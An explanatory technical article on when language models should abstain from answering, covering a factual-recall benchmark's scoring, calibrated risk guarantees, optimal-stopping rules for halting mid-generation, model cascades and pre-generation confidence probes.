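*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

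In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 per cent. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so it differs from the hallucination rate in Zhang and colleagues' example.

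We can calculate coverage and risk for two models from these figures if we count partial answers as abstentions. Fable 5.1 was right on 68 per cent of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent. Its coverage was therefore about 90 per cent and its risk about 24 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, so it was right on about 59 per cent of questions and wrong on fewer than 5 per cent. Its coverage was about 63 per cent and its risk about 7 per cent.

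Neither system has both higher coverage and lower risk than the other. Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly half a point, and Fable 5.1 is better if the penalty is smaller. The published figures don't show which one is better at recognising its own errors. To match Carbon, Fable 5.1 would have to withhold about 27 of every 90 answers, and about two thirds of those would have to be wrong. A good confidence score might achieve that, but the benchmark doesn't test one.

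A low hallucination rate proves little by itself. Gemini 4 Argon had one, but its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been right on more than about 48 per cent of questions, and it answered at most about half. The rate can also get worse while a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. If a later version answers 20 of the declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, its risk falls from 33 to 25 per cent, but its hallucination rate rises from 33 to 50 per cent because there are fewer abstentions in the denominator.

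Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for avoiding hallucination. The combination rewards abstention, but the size of the reward varies. For a model with 60 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 10 per cent, one more guess raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 0.59. At 30 per cent accuracy, with the same hallucination rate, the break-even chance is 0.43. A developer who tuned a model to this index would therefore use a threshold that depends on the model's accuracy, whereas Chow's threshold depends only on the penalties for errors and abstentions.

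Models have improved quickly on the net score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, frontier models scored slightly above 0. The October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 understates the progress.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who wants to keep risk below 20 per cent could choose a threshold of 0.72 from the ten-answer table, but the 17 per cent risk there is based on one error in six answers. A system with a true error rate of 40 per cent would make at most one error in six answers 23 per cent of the time.

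Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by comparing the limit with an upper bound on the true risk. They use labelled examples that played no part in training, now usually called a calibration set. If the system answers n of these examples and gets k wrong, the bound is the error rate b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, where the sum runs from j = 0 to k.

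The Clopper–Pearson bound is the true error rate b at which a system would make k or fewer errors in n answers with probability δ, where k is the number of errors observed. If no errors are observed (k = 0), b = 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 0.05, an operator needs 59 error-free answers to certify a risk below 5 per cent, and 299 to certify a risk below 1 per cent. Hoeffding's simpler bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, so certifying a risk below 5 per cent would take 600 error-free answers.

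If an operator tries many thresholds, one may pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove a guarantee that accounts for this. The operator fixes K candidate thresholds in advance, computes each bound with δ/K in place of δ, and picks the passing threshold that lets through the most answers. With 100 candidates, certifying an error rate of at most 5 per cent takes 149 error-free answers, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

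For language models, this kind of method is often called conformal abstention. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to turn any score into a guarantee. Its standard form produces a set of answers that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *COIN* that such sets typically include wrong answers too. Their method generates one answer per question and uses a Clopper–Pearson bound to decide which answers to release.

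The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the calibration and future questions together would not change any probabilities. In practice, both sets must come from the same source, and the model must stay the same. The procedure then has at least a 1 − δ probability of either finding no acceptable threshold or choosing one with a true risk below the limit. This does not ensure that any particular answer is correct, and it allows error rates to differ widely between topics. For example, a system that answers equally often on ten topics, with a 5 per cent error rate on nine and 50 per cent on the tenth, has a risk of 9.5 per cent and satisfies a limit of 10 per cent.

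Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. As the score they used semantic entropy, for which the model answers each question ten times and the experimenters measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They split the data in half at random 100 times, set the threshold on one half and measured risk on the other. The results for four of the models, with the Clopper–Pearson bound, were:

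| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Risk and coverage, limit 10% | Risk and coverage, limit 5% | Splits with no threshold, limit 5% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 8.6%, 52% | 3.8%, 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 8.6%, 57% | 5.7%, 30% | 99 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 9.0%, 94% | 4.2%, 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 8.8%, 100% | 4.0%, 62% | 0 |

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the coverage. LLaMA-3.1-8B made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B but could answer more questions under the 5 per cent limit, so semantic entropy must have separated its right and wrong answers better. For six of the seven models, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold for the 5 per cent limit in any of the 100 splits.

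For Vicuna-7B, a threshold for the 5 per cent limit was found in only one of 100 splits, and it let through too many errors. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts the 99 splits without a threshold as successes. But an operator who only just gets a threshold, perhaps after several attempts, should trust it less than the nominal 1 − δ suggests.

The experiments also depart from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou use δ instead of δ/K because, they argue, risk changes almost steadily with the threshold, so thresholds can be tested in order. Testing in order normally means stopping at the first failure, but their published algorithm goes through every score and keeps the last one that passes. Nearly all the measured risks were below the limits, so the method evidently works on these data, but the proof doesn't cover the version they ran. On TriviaQA, they counted an answer as correct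 if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. The limit therefore applies only to errors under that grading rule, and a sentence with one wrong date might count as correct.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls only the average risk over possible calibration sets, and only as these sets become large. An average risk of 10 per cent could mean 5 per cent for half of all operators and 15 per cent for the other half. An operator who calibrates once and relies on the result has good reason to prefer a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets, even if it lowers coverage somewhat.

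None of these procedures depends on where the score comes from, so an operator could calibrate first-token entropy in the same way as semantic entropy and get the same guarantee without generating ten answers. If the early score ranks answers less well, the system will have to decline more questions to stay under the limit, which reduces coverage. If the limit is too low, no threshold will meet it.

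### When the questions shift

A threshold set on last year's questions may let through too many errors on this year's. Recalibrating requires new questions with known answers, but a deployed system often gets only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it gives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes a method that keeps adjusting the threshold from such feedback. The method does not assume that the questions come from a stable source, and even allows an adversary to choose them in response to the system's earlier behaviour.

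The method gives each candidate threshold a weight and draws one at random for each question. Thresholds that lead to errors lose much more weight than those that lead to abstentions. One thumbs-down provides information about many thresholds. If the system released an answer with a score of 0.7, any threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer and feedback. If the system declined, any threshold above 0.7 would also have led it to decline. Using this information reduces the theoretical bound on the extra loss incurred while learning by a factor of √H for H thresholds, or ten for a hundred thresholds.

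The guarantee is that the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, T. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, the system answers 60 per cent of questions, and the excess is exactly √T. After 10,000 questions it has given 6,000 answers, of which 700 are wrong instead of the permitted 600, so the risk is 11.7 per cent. After a million questions the risk falls to 10.2 per cent. But if the system had answered only 500 of the first 10,000 questions, the same excess of 100 errors would mean a risk of 30 per cent. A system that always declines also meets the guarantee, so coverage has to be assessed separately.

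Lee and colleagues report that the method controlled risk in question answering and simulated dialogue, including tests with shifting and adversarial questions. In ordinary use, its weak point is likely to be user feedback. People can only flag errors they notice, and someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. If users approve fluent wrong answers, the method will count them as successes and lower the threshold, letting more of them through.

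## What is gained and lost by waiting

A calibrated threshold works with either an early or a late score, so calibration alone doesn't determine which gives the better decision. A first-step rule compares P(correct | prompt) with a threshold, and a later rule uses P(correct | prefix). The prefix contains the whole prompt and the tokens generated so far, so the later rule can use all the information available to the first-step rule, and more. Under ideal conditions, waiting therefore never makes the decision worse, but those conditions often fail in practice.

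### Why free evidence cannot hurt

Let V₀ be the probability of a correct answer given the prompt, Vₜ the same probability after t tokens, and r the fallback value. Under Chow's rule, a system that must decide immediately chooses whichever of answering and abstaining has the higher expected value. That value is max(r, V₀) at the first step and max(r, Vₜ) after t tokens.

If both probabilities are exact, Vₜ averaged over all possible continuations equals V₀. For example, if the chance of success were expected to rise from 50 to 60 per cent over the next ten tokens, it would have been 60 per cent from the start. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, cautions that this does not make waiting worthless. A stock price can also be a martingale, yet an option on the stock has value because its holder can see the price before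 deciding whether to buy.

Waiting improves the decision in the same way, even though it doesn't raise the expected probability. As a function of v, max(r, v) is flat up to r and rises from there, which makes it convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never below the function of the average, so

E[max(r, Vₜ)] ≥ max(r, E[Vₜ]) = max(r, V₀).

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of deciding at once. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) derives the same result for decision problems in general. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof. The action that looked best before the evidence arrived is still available afterwards, so choosing again can't lower the average.

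The gain from waiting depends on whether V₀ is below the fallback value r. If it is, the model would abstain if it decided early, and waiting gains E[(Vₜ − r)⁺], where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. This gain comes from answers that turn out to be worth giving. If V₀ is at or above r, the model would answer if it decided early, and waiting gains E[(r − Vₜ)⁺] by stopping attempts whose value has fallen below r.

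*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Good (1967) with the theorem that evidence cannot reduce expected utility if it takes no resources to gather, and lists the theorem's conditions. One is that the decider's actions do not change the probabilities of the facts in question. A monitor that only reads the text meets this condition, because the model would write the same words without it.

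### An attempt that can go two ways

Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of answering a question correctly. After some tokens it will have taken one of two equally likely approaches, one that leads to a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. The fallback value is 0.6. In Shaikh's setting, where abstaining means handing the question to a stronger model, this would be the value of a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, if the penalty for calling it is a tenth of the penalty for an error.

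A system that decides before generating abstains, because abstaining scores 0.6 and answering has an expected score of 0.5. A system that waits until it has started on an approach continues if the approach is good, scoring 0.9, and abstains if it is bad, scoring 0.6. The two approaches are equally likely, so waiting raises the average score by 0.15, to 0.75.

The gain changes with the fallback value:

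| Fallback value | Deciding at once | Waiting | Gain |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Waiting is most useful when the early choice between answering and abstaining is close. It is useless when the generated tokens would not change that choice, however much they reveal about the answer. A user who would accept almost any guess has no reason to wait, and neither does one who wants near-certainty from a model that can't provide it.

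### When waiting loses

The first premise to fail is that extra computation has no downside. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a study of when to cut a model's reasoning short, subtracts a penalty of λ per token from the value of the result. In the example, suppose the approach becomes clear after 200 tokens and a full answer takes another 800. The system that waits always generates the first 200 and needs the other 800 half the time, which makes 600 on average. Waiting is then worthwhile if λ is below 0.15/600, or 0.00025. The average includes the 800 tokens as well as the 200 before the decision because a system that abstains at once generates neither.

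In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) interpret λ as the increase in accuracy that would justify generating one more token, and they train their systems at values from 0 to 0.0002. Even at the highest value, the penalty for waiting in the example is 0.12, and waiting is still worthwhile. If the attempt were ten times as long, the penalty would be 1.2, more than any answer is worth. Waiting also takes up the user's time, which matters particularly if the result of a long wait is "I don't know".

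The argument also assumes that abstaining later is as good as abstaining at the start. This is no longer true once a user has read part of an answer, since the system can't take the text back. In the example, half of all attempts end in abstention after the model has begun to write. If showing an abandoned attempt does harm s, the gain from waiting falls to 0.15 − 0.5s, and waiting is better only if s is below 0.30. A provider can avoid the harm by withholding the text until the system decides whether to abstain, but the user sees nothing in the meantime.

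The remaining premise is that the later probability is exact. If the later score were 0.9 whichever approach the model had taken, the system would always answer and earn 0.50, which is 0.10 less than it would earn by deciding early. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a decider who knew how the score behaved would ignore it. Calibration on labelled examples would show that answers with a score of 0.9 are right only half the time, and the system would go back to abstaining. That would only bring the value back to 0.60, because reaching 0.75 requires a score that differs between the two approaches.

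The score doesn't have to identify the approach perfectly. If it is correct with probability a, and the system continues whenever the score is 0.9, the expected value is 0.35 + 0.4a, which exceeds 0.60 when a is above 0.625. A score that is correct two times in three is therefore good enough to justify waiting in this case, provided the compute used to generate the tokens is negligible.

### Abstention as an action

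Davidov and colleagues give the fullest formal treatment of these decisions. They add abstention to the model's vocabulary as an action it can take at any step. Taking it ends the attempt and earns r, while a finished answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Their general version also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, but with that penalty at zero, the value of a prefix is simply Vₜ. If a system abstains on a share α of questions and has selective accuracy S on the rest, its average reward is

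J = αr + (1 − α)S.

An optimal system abstains exactly when the expected value of continuing is below r. That value is hard to compute because it depends on when the system would abstain later, and those later decisions depend on the same comparison. Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity with a simpler rule, under which the system abstains as soon as Vₜ < r, where Vₜ is the chance of success if the model continues to the end without another opportunity to abstain.

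If the values are exact, this rule provably does at least as well as always answering, always abstaining, or applying the same test once at the first step. Both the first-step and dynamic systems decline the same questions at the start, but the dynamic system can also stop an attempt that goes wrong later. In the example, with a fallback value of 0.4, both systems begin to answer. The first-step system continues and scores 0.50, while the dynamic system abandons the bad approach and scores 0.65.

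A higher fallback value r normally raises selective accuracy and saves more computation. Davidov and colleagues write that a lower value gives higher selective accuracy, but this is a slip, because under their rule, as under Chow's, a lower value lets more doubtful answers through.

### What the simple rule misses

With the fallback value back at 0.6, the dynamic rule also abstains at once, because V₀ is 0.5. It earns 0.60 and misses the 0.15 that a system could gain by reading on. Davidov and colleagues allow for this in their comparison with a system that tests the value only once, at a fixed position k. Their guarantee is that the dynamic rule earns at least as much as the fixed one minus

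E[ 1{τ < k} · (Vₖ₋₁ − r)⁺ ],

where τ is the step at which the dynamic rule abstains. They call this term the expected recovery surplus. It counts attempts that the dynamic rule has already stopped but that would have climbed back above the fallback value by position k. In the example, half the attempts would have recovered to 0.9, so the surplus is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15. For a test at the first step, the surplus is always zero, since nothing can happen before it. The theorem therefore shows that the dynamic rule beats a first-step test, but not that it makes the best use of later evidence.

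According to an appendix to the paper, the rule nevertheless satisfies the condition for an optimal system. The appendix sets the value after continuing to zero because the system has abstained. But the condition uses the value the system would get if it did continue, which is 0.75 in the example, so under the condition the system should continue in a case where the rule makes it abstain.

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the underlying model is already optimal, meaning that no other way of choosing tokens would earn a higher reward. Such a model always produces a correct answer if one exists within the length limit, so its chance of success is either 1 or 0 from the start and never changes. Waiting therefore reveals nothing, and a single test at the first step would work just as well. The theorem doesn't cover models that sometimes choose a token that rules out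 a correct answer, and those are the models for which the timing of the decision matters.

Another of their results is that the simple rule gains little from each attempt it stops. Suppose no single token changes the probability of success by more than 0.02. The rule stops an attempt as soon as this probability drops below r, when it is at most 0.02 below, so abstaining is worth at most 0.02 more than finishing the answer. If the rule stops 30 per cent of attempts, it adds no more than 0.006 to the average reward. When stopping gains so little, it is often worth generating a few more tokens to see whether the attempt recovers.

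### The optimal-stopping rule

The rule that captures the missing 0.15 comes from the theory of optimal stopping. Let W be the value of a prefix when the system can still abstain later, and c the cost of the next token. At the last step W = max(r, V), and before that

W(prefix) = max( r, E[W(next prefix)] − c ).

The system abstains when r is the larger of the two. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general form of this recursion, the Snell envelope, which works backwards from the last step. In the example, W is 0.9 after the good approach and 0.6 after the bad one. Continuing is therefore worth 0.75 minus the cost of the tokens, and the system should continue if that exceeds 0.60.

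This rule and that of Davidov and colleagues compare different quantities with r. Two prefixes may both have a 0.5 chance of success, but one may be about to split into 0.9 and 0.1 while the other stays at 0.5 to the end. With a fallback value of 0.6, the system should continue from the first and abstain on the second, but no threshold on the current chance of success can separate them. Ehab and colleagues prove a similar result for a related problem, in which stopping means answering immediately. They show that the optimal policy can outperform the best fixed threshold by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the probabilities are exact. Their proof uses a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how much a fixed threshold loses on ordinary questions.

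Setting the threshold below the fallback value partly fixes this. A threshold of 0.4 would let the attempt in the example begin and stop it only on the bad approach, which gives the full value of 0.75. But the system would also release answers whose probability settled at 0.5, even though abstaining would be worth more. A threshold that starts low and rises to 0.6 by the end would avoid both mistakes.

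Shaikh shows when a moving threshold of this sort is enough. If every token provides independent evidence of the same quality about whether the answer will be right, the best policy is a threshold on the current probability that depends only on the step. Token costs and the value of further evidence pull it in opposite directions. A system that ignores later chances to hand over should do so when its probability of success is below

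q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ the cost of calling it, L the cost of an error, κ the cost of a token, and T − t the number of tokens left. With the fallback value of 0.6, 500 tokens to go and each token costing a ten-thousandth of an error, this threshold is 0.65. The tokens still to be paid for make it sensible to give up sooner. The chance to learn more and hand over later lowers the threshold again, and the recursion for W weighs the two effects.

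Shaikh's assumption also implies that uncertainty disappears quickly. If each token gives a yes-or-no signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, the bound on the decision's error rate halves about every 34 tokens. Real tokens are much less informative, because neighbouring ones repeat the same information and a model can be confidently wrong throughout. Shaikh accepts that the assumption is an idealisation and proves that a practical system's extra loss depends on how well calibrated its probabilities are. Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for handing over.

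In a first test with real models, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand programming tasks to one with 7 billion. Handing over during generation gave better results than checking finished answers with the same amount of compute, and the estimate of success became more accurate as the text grew. But the test used a constant threshold, so it did not test the optimal-stopping policy.

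W is also harder to learn than V because it changes with the fallback value and the token price. The labels for V don't depend on either, and any finished attempt provides one for each of its prefixes, since its answer was either right or wrong. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* handles this by first training a network to predict outcomes, then freezing it and fitting a separate stopping policy for each token price. An operator whose costs change would only have to refit the stopping policy.

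### How often attempts recover

The simple rule loses nothing if attempts that fall below the fallback value never rise back above it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence for this late in long answers, where it finds that further deliberation rarely reverses an earlier mistake. Its proposed method therefore ends the reasoning if the model hesitates, for example by writing "Wait", after using most of its allowed length. The method lets the reasoning continue after earlier hesitations, when a change of direction may still help.

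*BAGEN* (2026) tested models on tasks that take many turns, ending a run as soon as the model judged that it could not succeed. This saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but the overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and also had the highest rate of mistaken stops, 6.6 per cent. Whether the savings justify losing some successful runs depends on the price of a token.

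We can't tell from either finding how often a model recovers when its chance of success looks low at the first step. The recovery surplus could be largest there, because the model has not yet chosen an approach and still has the whole attempt to make.

### Experiments on mathematical problems

Davidov and colleagues tested their rule with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The models solve 88 and 87 per cent, respectively, of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, and 43 and 16 per cent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers trained a probe at every position, using the correctness of the final answer as the label. They call it a "confidence meter" in their summary for the ICML 2026 conference.

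They compared this with a probe trained only on the prompt, with asking the model whether it could answer, and with fine-tuning the model to choose between answering and abstaining. Each of these alternatives made a single decision, either before generation or at a fixed position, which was token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench. All the methods abstained equally often, so the comparison is at matched coverage. The results on OlympiadBench at 90 per cent abstention were:

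| Selective accuracy | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|--|--|--|
| Answering everything | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Best method using only the prompt | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Best method at token 100 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Checking at every token | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Checking at every token was better than the alternatives at every abstention rate, for both models and both sets of problems. The gain in value is smaller than the gain in selective accuracy because the system answers only a tenth of the questions. With a fallback value of 0.6, the dynamic system for Phi-3 averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.604 per question, and the prompt-only system averages 0.574. Declining every question would average 0.600, so the prompt-only system is worse than using no model, and the dynamic system is barely better. For Qwen, the dynamic system averages 0.631 and the prompt-only system 0.609, so both are worth using.

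Waiting saves less computation than abstaining before generation. At 10 per cent abstention, the dynamic method saved between 63 and 86 per cent as many tokens as the prompt-only probe. At 90 per cent abstention, it saved between 92 and 95 per cent as many, because most attempts ended early and the average stopping point was less than 15 per cent of the way through the full answer.

If we assume that declined attempts would have been of average length, say 1,000 tokens, the dynamic method at 90 per cent abstention generates roughly 45 to 70 more tokens per question than the prompt-only one. For Phi-3, it also gains 0.03 in value. The extra tokens are therefore worthwhile unless the penalty per token exceeds about 0.0004 of a correct answer, which is twice the highest penalty that Ehab and colleagues used.

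The poor results at fixed positions are puzzling. In theory, an exact probability at token 20 or 100 can't be a worse guide than an exact probability at the prompt. Yet on GSM8K at 70 per cent abstention, the best method at token 20 had a selective accuracy of 0.871 for Phi-3 and 0.885 for Qwen, hardly different from answering everything. The dynamic method reached 0.975 and 0.990, although at similar abstention rates it typically stopped after only 9 to 14 tokens, all of which are also available to a probe at token 20. Part of its advantage may therefore come from training on every position in each attempt, or from combining many readings, rather than from evidence in later text. The experiments show that the dynamic method works better than the single decisions tested, but they don't isolate the reason.

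The probes were also imperfectly calibrated, so Davidov and colleagues chose each threshold to produce a given abstention rate instead of setting it equal to a fallback value. This method only requires the probes to rank cases well, and on new data the abstention rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. The threshold can also be below the fallback value, which can recover some of what the simple rule misses, as in the two-way example. A probe trained on one set of problems still beat all the alternatives on the other set, which suggests that it had learned more than the typical wording of difficult questions. When the researchers added random noise to its estimates, accuracy fell gradually, and faster on the harder problems.

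### Abstaining before the larger model runs

Operators face a similar choice when they combine several models. In a cascade, a small model receives each question first and passes it to a larger, more expensive one if its confidence is low. The system can let the small model abstain for the whole cascade, or it can leave abstention to the last model, which means paying to run the larger model before deciding.

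Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, give the small model two confidence thresholds. The small model answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold and passes the question to the large model if its confidence is between the two. The system abstains if the small model's confidence is below the lower threshold. This can work because the same questions tend to be difficult for models of different sizes, so the small model's confidence helps predict what the large model will do.

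They illustrate the saving with a large model that abstains on 30 per cent of questions. Suppose the small model predicts a fifth of these abstentions, and four out of five of its own abstentions match the large model's. It then abstains correctly on 6 per cent of all questions and needlessly on 1.5 per cent. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, total cost falls by 6.75 per cent, while the abstention rate rises from 30 to 31.5 per cent.

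The researchers tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks. They measured performance with a loss that combined errors, computation and abstentions, averaged over different weights for each. Early abstention reduced this loss by 2.2 per cent on average. Computing costs fell by 13.0 per cent and the error rate by 5.0 per cent, while the share of questions declined rose by 4.1 percentage points. The benefit was largest for users who cared about computing costs and did not mind abstention much.

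Errors fell from 13.7 to 13.0 per hundred questions, but abstentions rose by about four. Withholding four answers at random would have removed nearly as many errors, so the main gain is the lower cost. This fits the argument about waiting, because consulting the larger model was often not worth the cost when the small model was already very uncertain.

On TriviaQA, early abstention increased the loss by 2.0 per cent, and by 16.9 per cent for one pair of OpenAI models. This could not happen with perfectly chosen thresholds, since the system could set the small model's abstention threshold to zero and behave as before. But Zellinger and colleagues fitted the thresholds on about 300 examples, and an extra threshold adds another possible source of error. The option to decide early or late is free of risk only if the system's probability estimates are accurate.

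### Halting in the middle of a response

In the work of both Davidov and colleagues and Zellinger and colleagues, the system either delivers a whole answer or withholds it. *LEMON*, published in October 2026, defines a selective generator, which can deliver part of an answer. Before the user sees each token, the selection function g takes the preceding prefix as input and returns 1 to deliver the token or 0 to withhold it and stop. The halting step is the position of the first token that g withholds. Abstaining at the first step is the special case in which g returns 0 on the prompt alone, so the halting step is 1 and the user sees nothing.

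Coverage and risk are then measured over tokens. Token-coverage is the average share of each full response that reaches the user. Selective risk is the average loss from delivered tokens divided by token-coverage, with each response weighted equally whatever its length. Suppose two full responses would each be ten tokens long. The user receives all of one, including one false token, and only the first four tokens of the other, all accurate. Token-coverage is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, and selective risk is (0.1 + 0)/(1 + 0.4), or about 7 per cent. If the other six tokens would have included three false ones, delivering both responses in full would have given a risk of 20 per cent.

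The researchers used these measures to evaluate a monitor that reads a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, using tasks where the response had to agree with a given text. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) averaged 8.9 for the better version of the monitor and 12.3 for the model's own token probabilities. With Llama-2-13B on one of the tasks, withholding 10 per cent of the text cut the rate of hallucinated tokens by more than 43 per cent, and 73 per cent of responses reached the user complete. Some of the labels came from another language model, so the results partly depend on what that model classified as a hallucination.

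This approach accounts for the fact that the system can't take back what the user has read, but it also counts every accurate token before the halt as a gain. That is reasonable for a summary whose first three sentences are useful without the fourth. But it overvalues a calculation that stops before the result, or a sentence that breaks off before the name the user asked for. In those cases, the user gets nothing useful from waiting and reading, so abstaining at the first step would have been better.

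## What can be predicted before the answer is written

A system that abstains before generating can use only the prompt and what the model computes from it. A probe can use the hidden state at the last prompt token to estimate whether the answer will be correct. The probabilities for the first answer token are a second signal. If the answer starts with the first output token, the two signals are closely related, because a single linear projection turns the final hidden state into that token's logits, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes. In practice they behave differently, partly because a probe must be trained on labelled questions, while the first-token probabilities need no training.

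### Predicting "I know" from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". A model's sampled answers to the same question can include both right and wrong ones, so they graded many answers and combined the grades into one label between 0 and 1. They added an extra output to the model, called a value head, which gave the prediction at the last token of the question. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but this didn't bring the large benefits they had hoped for on unfamiliar kinds of question.

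Those labels require an answer key. Semantic entropy, the score in Dong and Shinnou's tests, does not, and it has become the standard comparison for confidence scores. The experimenters use a second model to group the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where the sum runs over the groups and, in the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

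Suppose a model is asked ten times who wrote *Middlemarch*. It answers "George Eliot" four times, "Mary Ann Evans" three times and "Eliot" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.09, which suggests serious doubt, but all ten answers name the same person, so the entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, is 0. If the model had instead named George Eliot four times, Jane Austen three times and Charlotte Brontë three times, both entropies would be 1.09. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) explains that plain entropy works poorly because it can't tell these two cases apart.

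Generating all those answers takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reduces it with a Bayesian estimate that needs only 53 per cent as many samples for the same quality, but the model still has to answer several times. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids sampling at test time by training probes to predict from a hidden state whether semantic entropy will be high or low. The probes worked even at the last prompt token, for both short and long answers, so some of the disagreement between a model's answers can be predicted before it writes any of them.

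### Before and after the answer

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, measured how much a probe gains from access to the answer. They tested five instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. As the label for each question, they used the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong. Their probe learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state, instead of averaging them all equally. The AUROCs before and after generation were:

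| Model | SQuAD, before / after | Natural Questions, before / after | HotpotQA, before / after |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.73 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.69 |

On average, the answer adds 0.04 on SQuAD, almost nothing on Natural Questions and 0.07 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that the prompt already determines much of the uncertainty when answers are short, and that more of it arises during generation when the task takes several steps. On multiple-choice questions, Yeom and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.005 for instruction-tuned models.

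Small differences in the table deserve little weight. For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the probe did better by 0.04 without the answer, so probe training or chance can produce a gap of that size. The HotpotQA results need particular caution because in five of ten cases, probes trained on two different kinds of label had AUROCs that agreed to four digits, which is unlikely for separate training runs.

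The researchers also prompted each model to rate its confidence without answering. These ratings had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61, well below those of most of the probes, so the hidden states contain information that the ratings don't reflect.

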